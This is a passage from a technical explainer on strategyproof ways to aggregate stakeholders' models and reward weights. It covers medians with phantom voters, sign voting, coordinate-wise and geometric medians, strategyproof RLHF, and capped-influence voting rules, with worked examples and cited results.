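An even number of stakeholders needs more care, because there are two middle reports. If the stakeholder at 2 withdraws, the midpoint of the middle reports is (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5. The stakeholder at 6 can then report 11 and get (1 + 11)/2 = 6. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard repair, which is to add a fictitious voter with a fixed report. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports also works, since it is equivalent to adding a fictitious voter at minus infinity. The choice is easy to overlook in software because NumPy's median function averages the two middle values, while PyTorch's returns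 the lower one.

### Adding fixed votes

The ordinary median is one member of a family. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask each stakeholder only for a peak. If the rule must be anonymous, strategyproof and Pareto efficient, it has to take the form

$$x=\operatorname{median}(p_1,\dots,p_n,\;a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})$$

where the p's are the reported peaks and the a's are fixed votes, often called phantom voters, that the organiser sets in advance. Every rule of this form has all three properties.

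The fixed votes have a direct interpretation. Arrange them in increasing order and suppose that k stakeholders report the top of the permitted range and the rest report the bottom. The median is then exactly a_k. An organiser can therefore set each fixed vote by asking what the outcome should be when k stakeholders want as much as possible and the others as little as possible. On a range from 0 to 20, some possible answers are:

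| Fixed votes | Effect | Outcome in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 20, 20 | Ordinary median | 2 |
| 4, 8, 12, 16 | Proportional outcome when all peaks are at the ends | 6 |
| 0, 3, 3, 20 | Value stays at 3 unless four of the five want to move it the same way | 3 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | Highest report wins | 16 |

Only the second row satisfies proportionality. If k of five stakeholders are at 20 and the others at 0, proportionality requires an outcome of 20k/5, which fixes every a_k. These are the same points that gave the strategic equilibrium of the bounded mean.

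The third row suits organisations that already share a model and want broad agreement before changing it.

*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects the fixed votes to an equivalent description in terms of winning coalitions, in which the outcome is above a given level exactly when enough stakeholders want it to be. With the ordinary median, three of five stakeholders are enough at every level. With proportional fixed votes, one stakeholder can raise the value as far as 4, but going above 4 takes two, above 8 three, above 12 four, and above 16 all five.

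If the organiser gives up unanimity and efficiency, the formula has n + 1 fixed votes instead of n − 1. The result then always lies between the lowest and highest fixed votes, even if every stakeholder wants a value outside that range. An operator who keeps a parameter within a fixed range, whatever the participants want, is using a rule of this kind.

### Majority votes on signs

With an odd number of clients, majority voting on signs is a special case of the median, since the more common sign is the median of a list of +1s and −1s. If the signs come from the clients' updates and no update is zero, the winning sign is also the sign of the median update, because taking signs preserves order. Sign voting therefore keeps the median's direction and discards its size.

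Over many rounds it can still find the median. Suppose the server starts at 0 in the running example and moves the parameter by 0.1 each round in the direction that most stakeholders want. Four of the five vote to raise it until it reaches 1, and three vote to raise it from 1 to 2. Above 2, three vote to lower it. Training ends within 0.1 of the median, whereas averaging the gradients of squared losses would end at 5. A stakeholder who triples their gradient doesn't change the result, because the sign stays the same.

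Some methods described as votes work differently. In *Federated Learning via Plurality Vote*, each client holds values between −1 and 1 during training and converts them into votes at random, so that a value of 0.4 becomes a plus with probability 0.7. The server uses the majority sign for the finished network, but it starts the next round of training from the share of plus votes. In expectation, that share corresponds to the plain average of the clients' values. Each round therefore starts from a mean of bounded values, and a client who wants 0.4 may do better by always sending plus.

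The paper justifies the majority vote with a theorem about errors. If the clients make independent mistakes and are wrong less than half the time on average, the chance that the majority is wrong about a parameter shrinks exponentially with the number of clients. The theorem assumes that each parameter has a correct sign, which conflicting values do not determine. A version designed to resist attacks also weights clients by a credibility score based on the majority's choices, so honest clients with unusual values would lose influence.

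### Preferences over several parameters

A coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. If stakeholders' preferences are separable, meaning that the best value of one parameter never depends on the values of the others, the one-dimensional proof applies to each parameter and the rule is strategyproof. Border and Jordan proved a converse in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, showing that when preferences are separable, every strategyproof and unanimous rule splits into one-dimensional rules, one for each parameter. Storcken, Peters and colleagues (1997) found in *Strategy-proofness on Euclidean spaces* that this need not be true without unanimity for separable quadratic preferences.

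Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2020), in *Monotonic Norms and Orthogonal Issues in Multidimensional Voting*, give the exact condition for stakeholders whose dissatisfaction is a distance from their peak, measured in any consistent way. If two outcomes miss the peak in the same direction on every parameter, and one misses by at least as much as the other on each, the stakeholder must never prefer the one that misses by at least as much. Ordinary straight-line distance meets this condition, and so does a weighted version in which each stakeholder privately cares more about some parameters than others.

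Neural networks easily violate it. Suppose a network has two parameters and multiplies its input by u and then by v. One stakeholder wants the output to equal the input, so they submit (u, v) = (1, 1). The others submit (2, 0) and (2, 3). The coordinate-wise median is (2, 1), so the network doubles its input. If the first stakeholder reports v = 0.5 instead, the median becomes (2, 0.5) and the output equals the input. The stakeholder benefits from misreporting v because it compensates for the error in u. Deep networks multiply parameters from successive layers in the same way.

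If all stakeholders had the same known quadratic loss, the organiser could take medians along new axes on which the parameters no longer interact. But each stakeholder's model has its own interactions, and the organiser may not know them. Gershkov and colleagues show that when stakeholders privately weight separate parameters, only medians along the original axes are strategyproof in general, and that no axes work once even slight private interactions are allowed. Using a different kind of rule doesn't help much, because Border and Jordan found that non-separable preferences lead to dictatorship even if every loss is quadratic.

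Gershkov and colleagues cite results showing that, for a still broader class of preferences, a strategyproof rule must either let one stakeholder dictate the outcome or choose only among outcomes on a one-dimensional set. An organiser could work within that limit by fixing two models in advance and letting stakeholders vote on the mixing weight λ between them. Taking the median vote would be strategyproof if everyone's preferences along that line were single-peaked, which the organiser could test.

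Coalitions can manipulate the coordinate-wise median even when preferences are separable. Suppose five stakeholders vote on the signs of three parameters and care equally about each:

| Stakeholder | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | − | − |
| B | − | + | − |
| C | − | − | + |
| D | + | + | + |
| E | + | + | + |
| Majority | + | + | + |

A, B and C each lose on two of the three parameters, so a majority of stakeholders dislike most of the majority decisions. This is Anscombe's paradox. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, by Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, studies it for voters who weight issues differently. None of the three can gain by changing their votes on their own. But if all three vote minus on everything, minus wins on everything, and each gets the result they want on two parameters instead of one.

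The coalition works because each member gives up the one parameter it was winning in return for the two it was losing. Trades like this are impossible with one parameter but possible with two. For example, with peaks at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, −1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), at distance 1 from the first two stakeholders. If both report (0.5, 0.5), the outcome moves there and their distances fall to 0.71, while the third stakeholder's distance grows. Sui and Boutilier treat individual and group strategyproofness as separate requirements for this reason. Companies that negotiate before submitting their models could make such trades.

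### Outcomes that everyone would change

On a line, any set of n − 1 fixed votes gives an efficient rule. With two parameters, the possibilities are much narrower. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, collect three theorems for an odd number n of stakeholders who always prefer the outcome nearest their peak in straight-line distance. Each describes every anonymous and strategyproof rule that has one further property:

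| Further property | The rule must be a coordinate-wise median with |
|---|---|
| Continuity | n + 1 fixed votes on each axis |
| Unanimity | n − 1 fixed votes on each axis |
| Pareto efficiency | No fixed votes |

Kim and Roush proved the first in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (1984). Peters, van der Stel and Storcken proved the other two in papers from 1992 and 1993. In all three theorems the axes may be any two perpendicular lines, not only the original ones.

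Proportional fixed votes therefore lose their efficiency when there is a second parameter. With three stakeholders and a range from 0 to 1 for each parameter, the fixed votes are at 1/3 and 2/3. If the stakeholders' peaks are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0), the rule gives (1/3, 1/3), but all three peaks are closer to (1/4, 1/4).

According to *Generalized median solutions, strategy-proofness and strictly convex norms* (1993), no rule for two parameters can be anonymous, strategyproof and Pareto efficient unless the number of stakeholders is odd. This excludes the common case of two organisations merging their models. If their peaks are (1, 0) and (0, 1), taking the lower report for each parameter gives (0, 0), which is at distance 1 from both peaks. The midpoint is closer to both, at distance 0.71, but a rule that picks midpoints gives each organisation a reason to exaggerate its peak.

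Dropping anonymity adds few alternatives. *Strategy-proofness, Pareto optimality and strictly convex norms* (2001) shows that without anonymity, the strategyproof and efficient rules in two dimensions are medians whose winning coalitions can differ from simple majorities, except for some special rules in which only three stakeholders have any influence.

With three or more parameters, even an odd number of stakeholders is no protection. Suppose each of three stakeholders wants to change a different parameter, so that their peaks are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For each parameter, two of the three reports are 0. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), at distance 1 from everyone. The average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and its distance from each peak is

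$$\sqrt{(2/3)^2+(1/3)^2+(1/3)^2}\approx 0.82$$

All three stakeholders prefer the average to the median. If 0 is the pre-trained value, the median discards every change that anyone wanted. This happens whenever each group of stakeholders fine-tunes its own part of the network and no part has majority support. *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* shows that when stakeholders judge outcomes by straight-line distance in at least three dimensions, no continuous, anonymous and strategyproof rule is efficient, so other rules of this kind share the median's fault.

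How stakeholders measure distance matters, though. If their dissatisfaction is the sum of the absolute gaps on each parameter, the average is 4/3 away from every peak and the median is only 1 away. The coordinate-wise median always minimises total dissatisfaction measured this way, so it is efficient under that measure.

The possible damage also depends on the measure of loss. For two parameters and an odd number of stakeholders, Goel and Hann-Caruthers calculate how much larger the total straight-line distance can be than the lowest possible total. The worst-case ratio is

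$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\sqrt{n^2+1}}{n+1}$$

which is about 1.12 for three stakeholders and 1.20 for five, and approaches 1.41 as n grows. No other deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof rule has a better worst case. For d parameters, they cite an upper bound of √d, which would be about 31,600 for a network with a billion parameters. Actual losses may be far smaller, but a bound that loose offers no reassurance.

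With squared losses there is a useful guarantee for any number of parameters. For a single parameter, let μ be the mean of the peaks, m their median and σ their standard deviation. Then

$$|\mu-m|\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i|p_i-m|\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i|p_i-\mu|\;\le\;\sigma$$

The middle step holds because the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. The total squared loss at the median, nσ² + n(m − μ)², is therefore at most 2nσ², twice the loss at the mean. The factor of two still holds when losses are summed across parameters. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, trace the underlying inequality to Hotelling and Solomons in 1932. In the running example, the loss is 217 at the median and 172 at the mean, a ratio of 1.26. The bound applies only to the total, so one stakeholder could still bear most of the loss.

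### The choice of axes

Rotating the axes before taking a mean and rotating back afterwards changes nothing, but doing the same with a coordinate-wise median can change who wins. Take the three peaks at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) again, and call the parameters x, y and z. Instead of voting on these, let the stakeholders vote on three perpendicular combinations of them:

| Quantity | First stakeholder | Second stakeholder | Third stakeholder | Median |
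|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y + z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x − y | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x + y − 2z | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Solving for x, y and z gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first two stakeholders are now at distance 0.71 from the outcome and the third at 1.22. If the organiser swaps the roles of y and z in these combinations, the outcome becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the first and third stakeholders are the closer pair. Whoever chooses the axes can therefore choose which pair the outcome favours. Under straight-line distance, each of these choices is strategyproof for individuals, so strategyproofness does not determine which axes to use.

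Legislatures deliberately choose which axes to vote on. In 1974 the United States Congress stopped voting on spending one programme at a time and began voting on the total budget first. With two programmes, this change rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Gershkov and colleagues show that such a rotation often improves welfare, measured by squared losses. If voters' peaks on two issues are independent and follow the same log-concave distribution, voting on the total and the difference achieves at least 88% of the best possible welfare in a large electorate. When peaks on the two issues are independent, voting on the original issues is generally not optimal.

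In a reward model like the one for heart transplants, each axis is an issue on which people can hold opinions, such as life years gained or the transplant rate. A single parameter of a chatbot, however, affects answers on many subjects, and nobody has a view on what its value should be.

Some of a network's axes are also arbitrary in a stricter sense. Certain pairs of matrices in a language model's attention layers, like the two matrices of a LoRA adapter, affect its answers only through their product, so an engineer can rotate one and apply the opposite rotation to the other without changing any answer. If the engineer applies the same rotations to every stakeholder's model, the mean still produces the same answers, but the coordinate-wise median may produce different ones, so the outcome of a median vote can depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

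An organiser can reduce the problem by taking medians of quantities that people understand, such as the weights in a reward model, and training the network on the result. If the rule has to operate on raw parameters, the organiser can test it by repeating the merge under several rotations that leave the submitted models' answers unchanged. If the merged model's answers on disputed prompts change, the outcome depends partly on the choice of axes.

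### Strategyproof learning from human feedback

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening and co-authors (2025), applies the median to reward models instead of network parameters. Each of k labellers compares pairs of responses. A labeller's reward for a response is θ·φ, where φ lists the response's features and θ is the labeller's private weight vector. A labeller may answer as if they had a different θ. The developer wants a model that maximises the labellers' average reward.

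A labeller can easily gain by misreporting under the usual approach, which maximises the average of the fitted rewards. Suppose two labellers have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model chooses between response a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and response b, with features (3/4, 0). If both labellers report honestly, the total reward is 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so the model chooses a and the first labeller gets 1/2. If the first labeller instead reports weights (1, −1), the totals become 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b, so the model chooses b and that labeller gets 3/4. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-served labeller.

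A single liar can do far more damage by using a feature that nobody cares about. In the paper's construction, with numbers filled in, nine labellers each put a weight of 1/9 on the first feature and nothing on the others, while the tenth puts a weight of 1 on the second. Response a has features (0.9999, 0, 0), and response b has (0, 0.01, 0.99995). If everyone answers honestly, a wins with a total reward of 0.9999. The tenth labeller gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b, so they report (0, 0, 1), pretending to care only about the third feature. Response b now appears to be worth 0.99995 in total and wins narrowly. Its true total is 0.01, so the lie reduces the labellers' total reward by 99%.

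The example relies on the liar's vector being as long as the other nine put together. Scaling every vector to length one would defeat this attack, but not the simpler one with two labellers, where the liar's vector becomes (0.71, −0.71) and b still wins by 0.53 to 0.50.

The paper also proves that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. The proof turns any election into a learning problem in which each candidate is a response with its own feature. A voter's favourite earns a reward of 1, their second choice just under 1, and every other candidate almost nothing. A strategyproof learning method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof voting rule either follows a dictator or allows at most two of the candidates to ever win.

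A dictatorship and a rule limited to two candidates can both give very bad results. If the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite, and everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite last, the dictator's favourite gets a total of about 1, while the second choice would get almost k. If the rule can only choose between two candidates, the voters may all agree on others and get almost nothing. Randomising does not avoid the bound, because a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over dictators and rules limited to two candidates. With enough candidates, when every voter has a different favourite but the same second choice, such a lottery almost always misses that shared choice.

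With ten labellers, the guarantee can therefore be at most a tenth of the best welfare, however much data they provide. This limit is a worst case over unrestricted preferences. Kleine Buening and co-authors get around it as Moulin did, by restricting the problem.

Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first fits a weight vector to each labeller's answers by maximum likelihood. It surrounds each fitted vector with a confidence set of vectors that are statistically compatible with those answers. It then takes one vector from each set, computes their coordinate-wise median, and repeats this for all possible combinations. It scores each possible policy (a way of choosing responses) by its reward under the least favourable of these medians and selects the policy with the highest score. This pessimism guards against policies that look good only because the data contain little information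 about them.

The main restriction is that policies must be able to set each feature's average value independently, anywhere within its range. The best policy for a given weight vector then sets every feature with a positive weight to its maximum and every feature with a negative weight to its minimum. Only the signs of the median matter, so if the labellers' weights are known exactly, the algorithm amounts to a majority vote on whether to maximize or minimize each feature. A labeller therefore cannot get a better result by misreporting which direction they prefer.

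Without the box, a labeller can manipulate the median even when the weights are known exactly. Suppose three labellers have weights (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and the only options are responses a and b from the first example. The median is (0.5, 0.4), which selects a and gives the first labeller 0.70. If the first labeller reports (1, 0) instead, the median becomes (0.5, 0), which selects b and gives them 0.75. The box is a strong assumption for language models because real responses have many trade-offs between features. For example, an answer cannot be as short as possible and also as complete as possible.

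When the weights have to be estimated, strategyproofness becomes approximate, because estimation errors can flip the sign of a median. With high probability, a labeller's gain from lying is at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The factor κ_i is small when labeller i's comparisons provide information about every policy the model might adopt. Ordinary guarantees only require the comparisons to cover the best policy well, but this one requires them to cover every policy, because a lie could lead the model to adopt any of them. Labellers cannot affect κ_i, because the developer chooses the comparisons. Quadrupling n halves the bound, but the constant grows exponentially with the largest possible reward.

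The paper's second bound limits how far average welfare falls below the best possible. Part of it grows with k√(d/n), so doubling the number of labellers requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part the same. The other part shrinks roughly as √(d/k), which supposedly makes the method approach the best policy as more labellers join.

That last step is sound only if preferences are spread symmetrically. It relies on a lemma that the median of many independent weight vectors comes close to their mean, which fails for lopsided distributions. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3. The mean is 0.6, so maximizing average welfare requires as much of the feature as possible. But the median is −1, so the algorithm reduces the feature to its minimum no matter how many labellers take part.

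## Taking the geometric median

The coordinate-wise median treats a model as a list of separate votes, so its result can depend on the choice of axes. The geometric median treats each model as a single point and picks the vector whose distances to all the submitted vectors add up to the least:

$$g=\arg\min_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z-\theta_i\rVert$$

Here θ_i is stakeholder i's vector and the bars mean straight-line distance. The geometric median is the ordinary median when there is only one parameter, and it is unique whenever the submitted vectors do not all lie on one line. Two vectors always lie on one line, and every weighted average of them has the same total distance to the two, so the rule cannot settle a dispute between two organisations.

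### One unit of force each

The gradient of the distance ‖z − θ_i‖ is (z − θ_i)/‖z − θ_i‖, a vector of length one. At the minimum the gradients sum to zero, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\theta_i-g}{\lVert\theta_i-g\rVert}=0$$

Each stakeholder in effect pulls the outcome towards their own vector with a force of one, whatever the distance, and the outcome rests where the pulls cancel. It can rest exactly on one stakeholder's vector if the others' combined pull is no greater than one, because that stakeholder's pull can then hold it there.

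Under the geometric median, each stakeholder pulls on the outcome equally hard, regardless of distance. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this the fairness principle of "one voter, one vote with a unit force". Under the mean, pull grows with distance, so at the outcome of 5 in the running example, the stakeholder at 16 pulls eleven times as hard as the one at 6. With the geometric median, a stakeholder who exaggerates by moving straight away from the outcome does not change it.

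Each stakeholder divides one unit of force among the parameters. Someone whose peak differs from the outcome by 16 on one parameter and by 1 on another pulls with a force of 0.998 on the first and 0.062 on the second. Under the coordinate-wise median, they would pull with full force on both.

The principle ignores how strongly stakeholders care. A patients' association that regards an answer as dangerous pulls no harder than an insurer that finds it slightly inconvenient. Equal force also does not guarantee a proportional share of the outcome. If more than half the stakeholders submit the same vector, the rest cannot balance their pull, and the geometric median is that vector.

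### Staying among the submitted models

The geometric median always lies in the convex hull of the submitted vectors, which is the set of all their weighted means. If a point is outside the hull, a flat boundary separates it from all the submitted vectors. Every stakeholder then pulls it towards the same side, so the pulls cannot cancel and the point cannot be the median.

The geometric median always lies among the mixtures of the submitted models, so an organiser who has tested those mixtures has tested the region that contains it. The coordinate-wise median can fall outside that region. For example, when three stakeholders each want to raise a different parameter from 0 to 1, the geometric median equals the mean and keeps a third of each change, while the coordinate-wise median keeps none. If stakeholders judge outcomes by straight-line distance, the geometric median is also Pareto efficient,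 because it minimises the total distance to all stakeholders, and any outcome closer to one and no further from the others would have a smaller total.

Rotating the axes leaves every distance unchanged, so it cannot change which point the geometric median picks, but changing the units can. El-Mhamdi and colleagues place three vectors evenly around a circle, so that their pulls cancel at the centre. Stretching one axis by about 15% leaves the centre where it was, but the pulls there no longer cancel, and the geometric median moves towards one of the three vectors. The mean and the coordinate-wise median do not have this problem. With the geometric median, recording life years in months in a reward model could change the result. In some networks, an engineer can also change the distances by doubling the parameters leading into a hidden unit and halving those leading out, even though the network's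 answers stay the same.

### Computing it by reweighting

No general formula gives the geometric median directly, but rearranging the balance of forces suggests a method, Weiszfeld's algorithm:

$$z_{k+1}=\frac{\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i \beta_i},\qquad \beta_i=\frac{1}{\max(\varepsilon,\ \lVert z_k-\theta_i\rVert)}$$

The algorithm starts from a guess z_k, such as the mean. It weights each model by one over its distance from the guess, takes the weighted mean as the next guess, and repeats. The small number ε prevents division by zero when the guess equals a submitted model. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) adapted a smoothed version to federated learning.

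*FedReFT* (2025), which applies the rule to federated fine-tuning, explains why the method works. If d is the current distance to a model, then

$$\lVert z-\theta_i\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\lVert z-\theta_i\rVert^2}{2d}+\frac d2$$

with equality at the current guess. Each step minimises the sum of the right-hand sides, which is a weighted least-squares problem and so has a weighted mean as its solution. Apart from the small effect of ε, the total distance can therefore never rise from one step to the next.

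The estimate can approach the geometric median slowly. In the running example, it starts at the mean of 5 and moves to 4.47, 3.86 and 3.27 in the first three steps, while the true answer is 2. The experiments in *FedSECA* (2024) use three steps. An organiser who stops that early may be using a rule somewhere between the mean and the median, so the published description of the rule should state the stopping point.

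Stakeholders who don't trust a central server can exchange vectors directly, but faulty participants may then leave them with different sets of vectors. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) gives a method by which honest participants converge on nearly the same result. Its error is at most 2√d times the best that any method could guarantee, where d is the number of parameters, or about 63,000 times for a billion parameters. In tests with ten clients, one of them faulty, the method kept accuracy above 78% in every setting.

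### What a colluding minority can do

Because force is limited, a minority cannot drag the outcome anywhere it likes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this by adapting an argument from 1989 by Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw. Suppose t stakeholders are truthful and s collude, with s < t. Let Δ be the distance from the truthful stakeholders' own geometric median to the furthest of them. Seen from a point far away, the truthful stakeholders all lie in nearly the same direction, so their pulls almost add up to t, and the colluders can supply at most s. Working out where the two could balance shows that the outcome stays within

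$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1-s^2/t^2}}$$

of the truthful stakeholders' geometric median. With one colluder against nine, this is 1.006Δ. With two against three it is 1.34Δ, and with 49 against 51 it is 3.6Δ. If the stakeholders at 6 and 16 in the running example collude against those at 0, 1 and 2, the outcome must stay within 1.34 of 1. The most they can achieve is 2, which they already get by being honest.

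The limit depends on Δ, so it is weakest when the truthful stakeholders disagree widely. It also protects them only when they are a majority. Three colluders out of five can choose the outcome by submitting the same vector.

The guarantee covers a single aggregation, but training may repeat the aggregation thousands of times. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proved that in large enough linear models, a small hostile minority of the data can make almost any model a stationary point of training, even when the geometric median combines the gradients. With many parameters, honest gradients point in nearly unrelated directions, so they barely reinforce one another. With one hostile example per hundred honest ones, the attack becomes possible at about 1.7 million parameters.

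### Why one strategist can still gain

Under the geometric median, a stakeholder can gain by changing the direction of its pull, though not by exaggerating distance alone. Suppose that stakeholder A's peak is (0, 0), B's is extremely far to the right, and C's is (0, 2). Three unit forces cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart. B always pulls to the right, so the outcome has to lie on a line rising from A at 60 degrees. If everyone is honest, the outcome is (0.58, 1), at a distance of 1.15 from C's peak. If C reports (0, 3) instead, the outcome moves up the line to (0.87, 1.5), at a distance of exactly 1. This is the closest point on the line to C's peak, so exaggerating further would overshoot. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this arrangement to show that one stakeholder can reduce its distance from the outcome by a factor of 2/√3, or about 1.15.

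Making the rule strategyproof would bring back fixed axes. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, considers rules that are anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof under straight-line distance. The rules must also shift the outcome by the same amount when every report shifts by that amount, and prevent any single report from moving the outcome arbitrarily far. Every such rule picks the value at a fixed rank, such as the third lowest of five, along each axis in a fixed perpendicular set. The geometric median meets the other conditions but has no fixed axes, so it cannot be strategyproof.

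The same paper gives a bound for the coordinate-wise median that, unlike √d, does not grow with the number of parameters. Gravin and Jia proved in 2025 that this median's total distance from the stakeholders is at most √(6√3 − 8) ≈ 1.55 times the minimum. The geometric median attains that minimum when reports are honest, so choosing it over the coordinate-wise median reduces the total distance by at most about 35%. Jia also proves that with three or more stakeholders, no anonymous strategyproof rule has a better worst-case ratio than the coordinate-wise median.

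### The flattened electorate

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no fixed factor, whether 1.15 or larger, covers every electorate. Their construction puts four equal groups of voters at (X, 1), (X, −1), (−X, 1) and (−X, −1), where X is large. The voters are polarised on the first parameter and nearly agree on the second. By symmetry, their geometric median is (0, 0).

Suppose one more voter joins. They can obtain any point where the others' combined pull is at most one by reporting that point. They can move the outcome further in directions where that pull grows more slowly. Moving the outcome straight towards or away from a voter leaves that voter's pull unchanged, while moving it sideways changes the pull's direction. Most of the voters lie almost along the first axis, so the combined pull grows X² times faster across that axis than along it. With X = 10, the points the new voter can obtain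 form an ellipse a hundred times longer than it is wide.

Suppose the new voter's peak is just outside this ellipse. An honest report moves the outcome to a point on the edge where the voter's pull balances the others', but that need not be the point nearest the peak. In the construction, the honest pull runs about 6 degrees from the long axis, while the shortest route from the peak to the edge runs about 84 degrees from that axis. By reporting the nearest point instead, the voter cuts the outcome's distance from the peak to about a fifth. In a large electorate, the distance shrinks by a factor close to (1 + X²)/(2X), which grows without limit as X does.

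Such a large factor can correspond to a very small gain. In the proof, the honest outcome is only V^(−3/2) from the new voter's peak, where V is the number of other voters. With 10,000 of them, that distance is a millionth of a unit, while the electorate's camps are 20 units apart. The peak also has to be in a very precise place, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that such strong incentives are unlikely in practice.

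They are more worried about what happens when everyone behaves strategically. A voter's best false report lies closer than their true position to the line along which the others already disagree. If many voters report this way, the reports lie closer to that line than the voters' real positions do, which strengthens the next voter's incentive to do the same. Eventually the vote might ignore all but the most polarised parameter. In the medical example, stakeholders bitterly divided over one treatment could lose any say over everything else. The argument is informal, and the paper neither proves nor simulates it, but an organiser could check whether reports move closer to the line from round to round.

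### Large electorates and rescaled space

For large electorates there is a limit on what one voter can gain, and it depends on how unevenly the others resist. Let H be the Hessian of the average distance at the geometric median, a matrix that records how quickly the combined pull builds up in each direction. Its skewness is

$$\text{skew}(H)=\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\frac{\lVert Hu\rVert}{u^{\mathsf T}Hu}-1$$

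El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the other voters' reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution over at least five parameters. With enough voters, lying then almost certainly cannot reduce a voter's distance from the outcome by a factor of more than about 1 + skew(H).

Let Λ be the ratio between the strongest and the weakest resistance. The paper shows that the skewness lies between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and Λ − 1. Kantorovich's inequality, a standard result about such matrices, implies that the skewness equals the lower bound for any number of parameters. There is therefore nothing to gain when resistance is equal in every direction. A ratio of 4 allows a gain by a factor of 1.25, and a ratio of 100 allows a factor of about 5. The theorem doesn't state how many voters are enough for this limit to hold, so it guarantees nothing for a group as small as five companies merging their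 models.

The paper's simulation drew 500,000 vectors from a two-dimensional normal distribution and added 5,000 strategic voters, about 1% of the votes, who all shared one target. A search over possible false reports found larger gains as the distribution became more stretched. This agrees with the theory, but the simulation tested a bloc acting together rather than a single voter, and used fewer dimensions than the theorem covers.

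Voters can gain more if they care most about the parameters they disagree on. With Λ = 100, a voter who gives the polarised parameter three times the importance of the other can gain a factor of about 15 by their own measure of distance.

The proposed remedy is a skewed geometric median. The organiser rescales the space to shrink the polarised directions, computes the geometric median there and then reverses the scaling. Voters then pull less along the polarised directions and more along the others. In a large electorate, a voter whose priorities exactly match the scaling can gain almost nothing by lying. But rescaling moves the outcome, which changes the resistance the organiser was trying to match. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable scaling always exists and how to compute it. A single scaling also cannot match voters with different priorities, and whoever sets it decides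 which disagreements count for less.

### Capping one person's influence

Limiting each voter's force does not always limit their influence, because if only one person has scored an item, the median is that person's score, however extreme. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) studies votes in which each person scores only a few of many alternatives, as on a video platform. It requires that removing any one voter change each alternative's result by at most L, a condition called L-Lipschitz resilience. A group of F voters can then shift a result by at most F × L. Neither the mean nor the median meets this condition for any L.

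Their quadratically regularised median does, by adding one more force:

$$\text{QrMed}_L(\theta)=\arg\min_{z}\ \frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_{i}|z-\theta_i|$$

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the result towards zero with a force of z/L. Each voter pulls with a force of at most one, which can stretch the spring by at most L. In the running example, the result is 0.3 with L = 0.1, 1 with L = 1, and the ordinary median of 2 with L = 10.

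Because of this protection, a small group can be unanimous about a value and still not get it. If all five stakeholders wanted 16, the result with L = 1 would be 5, because together they can stretch the spring only that far. The choice of zero therefore matters as much as the choice of L. In a merged model, the natural zero is the pre-trained value, so the rule would favour whoever trained the base model until enough stakeholders wanted a change.

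Voters also use scales differently. One reviewer's 7 may mean the same as another's 9, just as two people with identical rankings can have reward vectors of different lengths. Allouah and colleagues built an algorithm called Mehestan to correct for this without giving anyone too much influence:

1. It rescales each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of voters who scored some of the same alternatives, it compares the gaps between those scores. It combines the comparisons into a multiplier for each voter.
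3. It finds an amount to add to each voter's scores in the same way.
4. It takes the quadratically regularised median of the adjusted scores for each alternative.

Steps 2 and 3 use a second capped rule, which clips extreme values to a window around a regularised median and then averages all the values. The window widens as the number of voters grows, so with enough voters the rule becomes the ordinary mean.

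Mehestan is L-Lipschitz resilient as a whole. It also recovers preferences that all voters share, up to a change of scale, if every two voters have scored at least two common alternatives differently and each alternative has more than

$$N_0=\frac8L\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest non-zero gap}}\right)^2$$

voters. For four alternatives with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and L = 0.1, that is 80 × 16 = 1,280 voters each. Halving L doubles the requirement, so tighter protection against individuals demands more participation.

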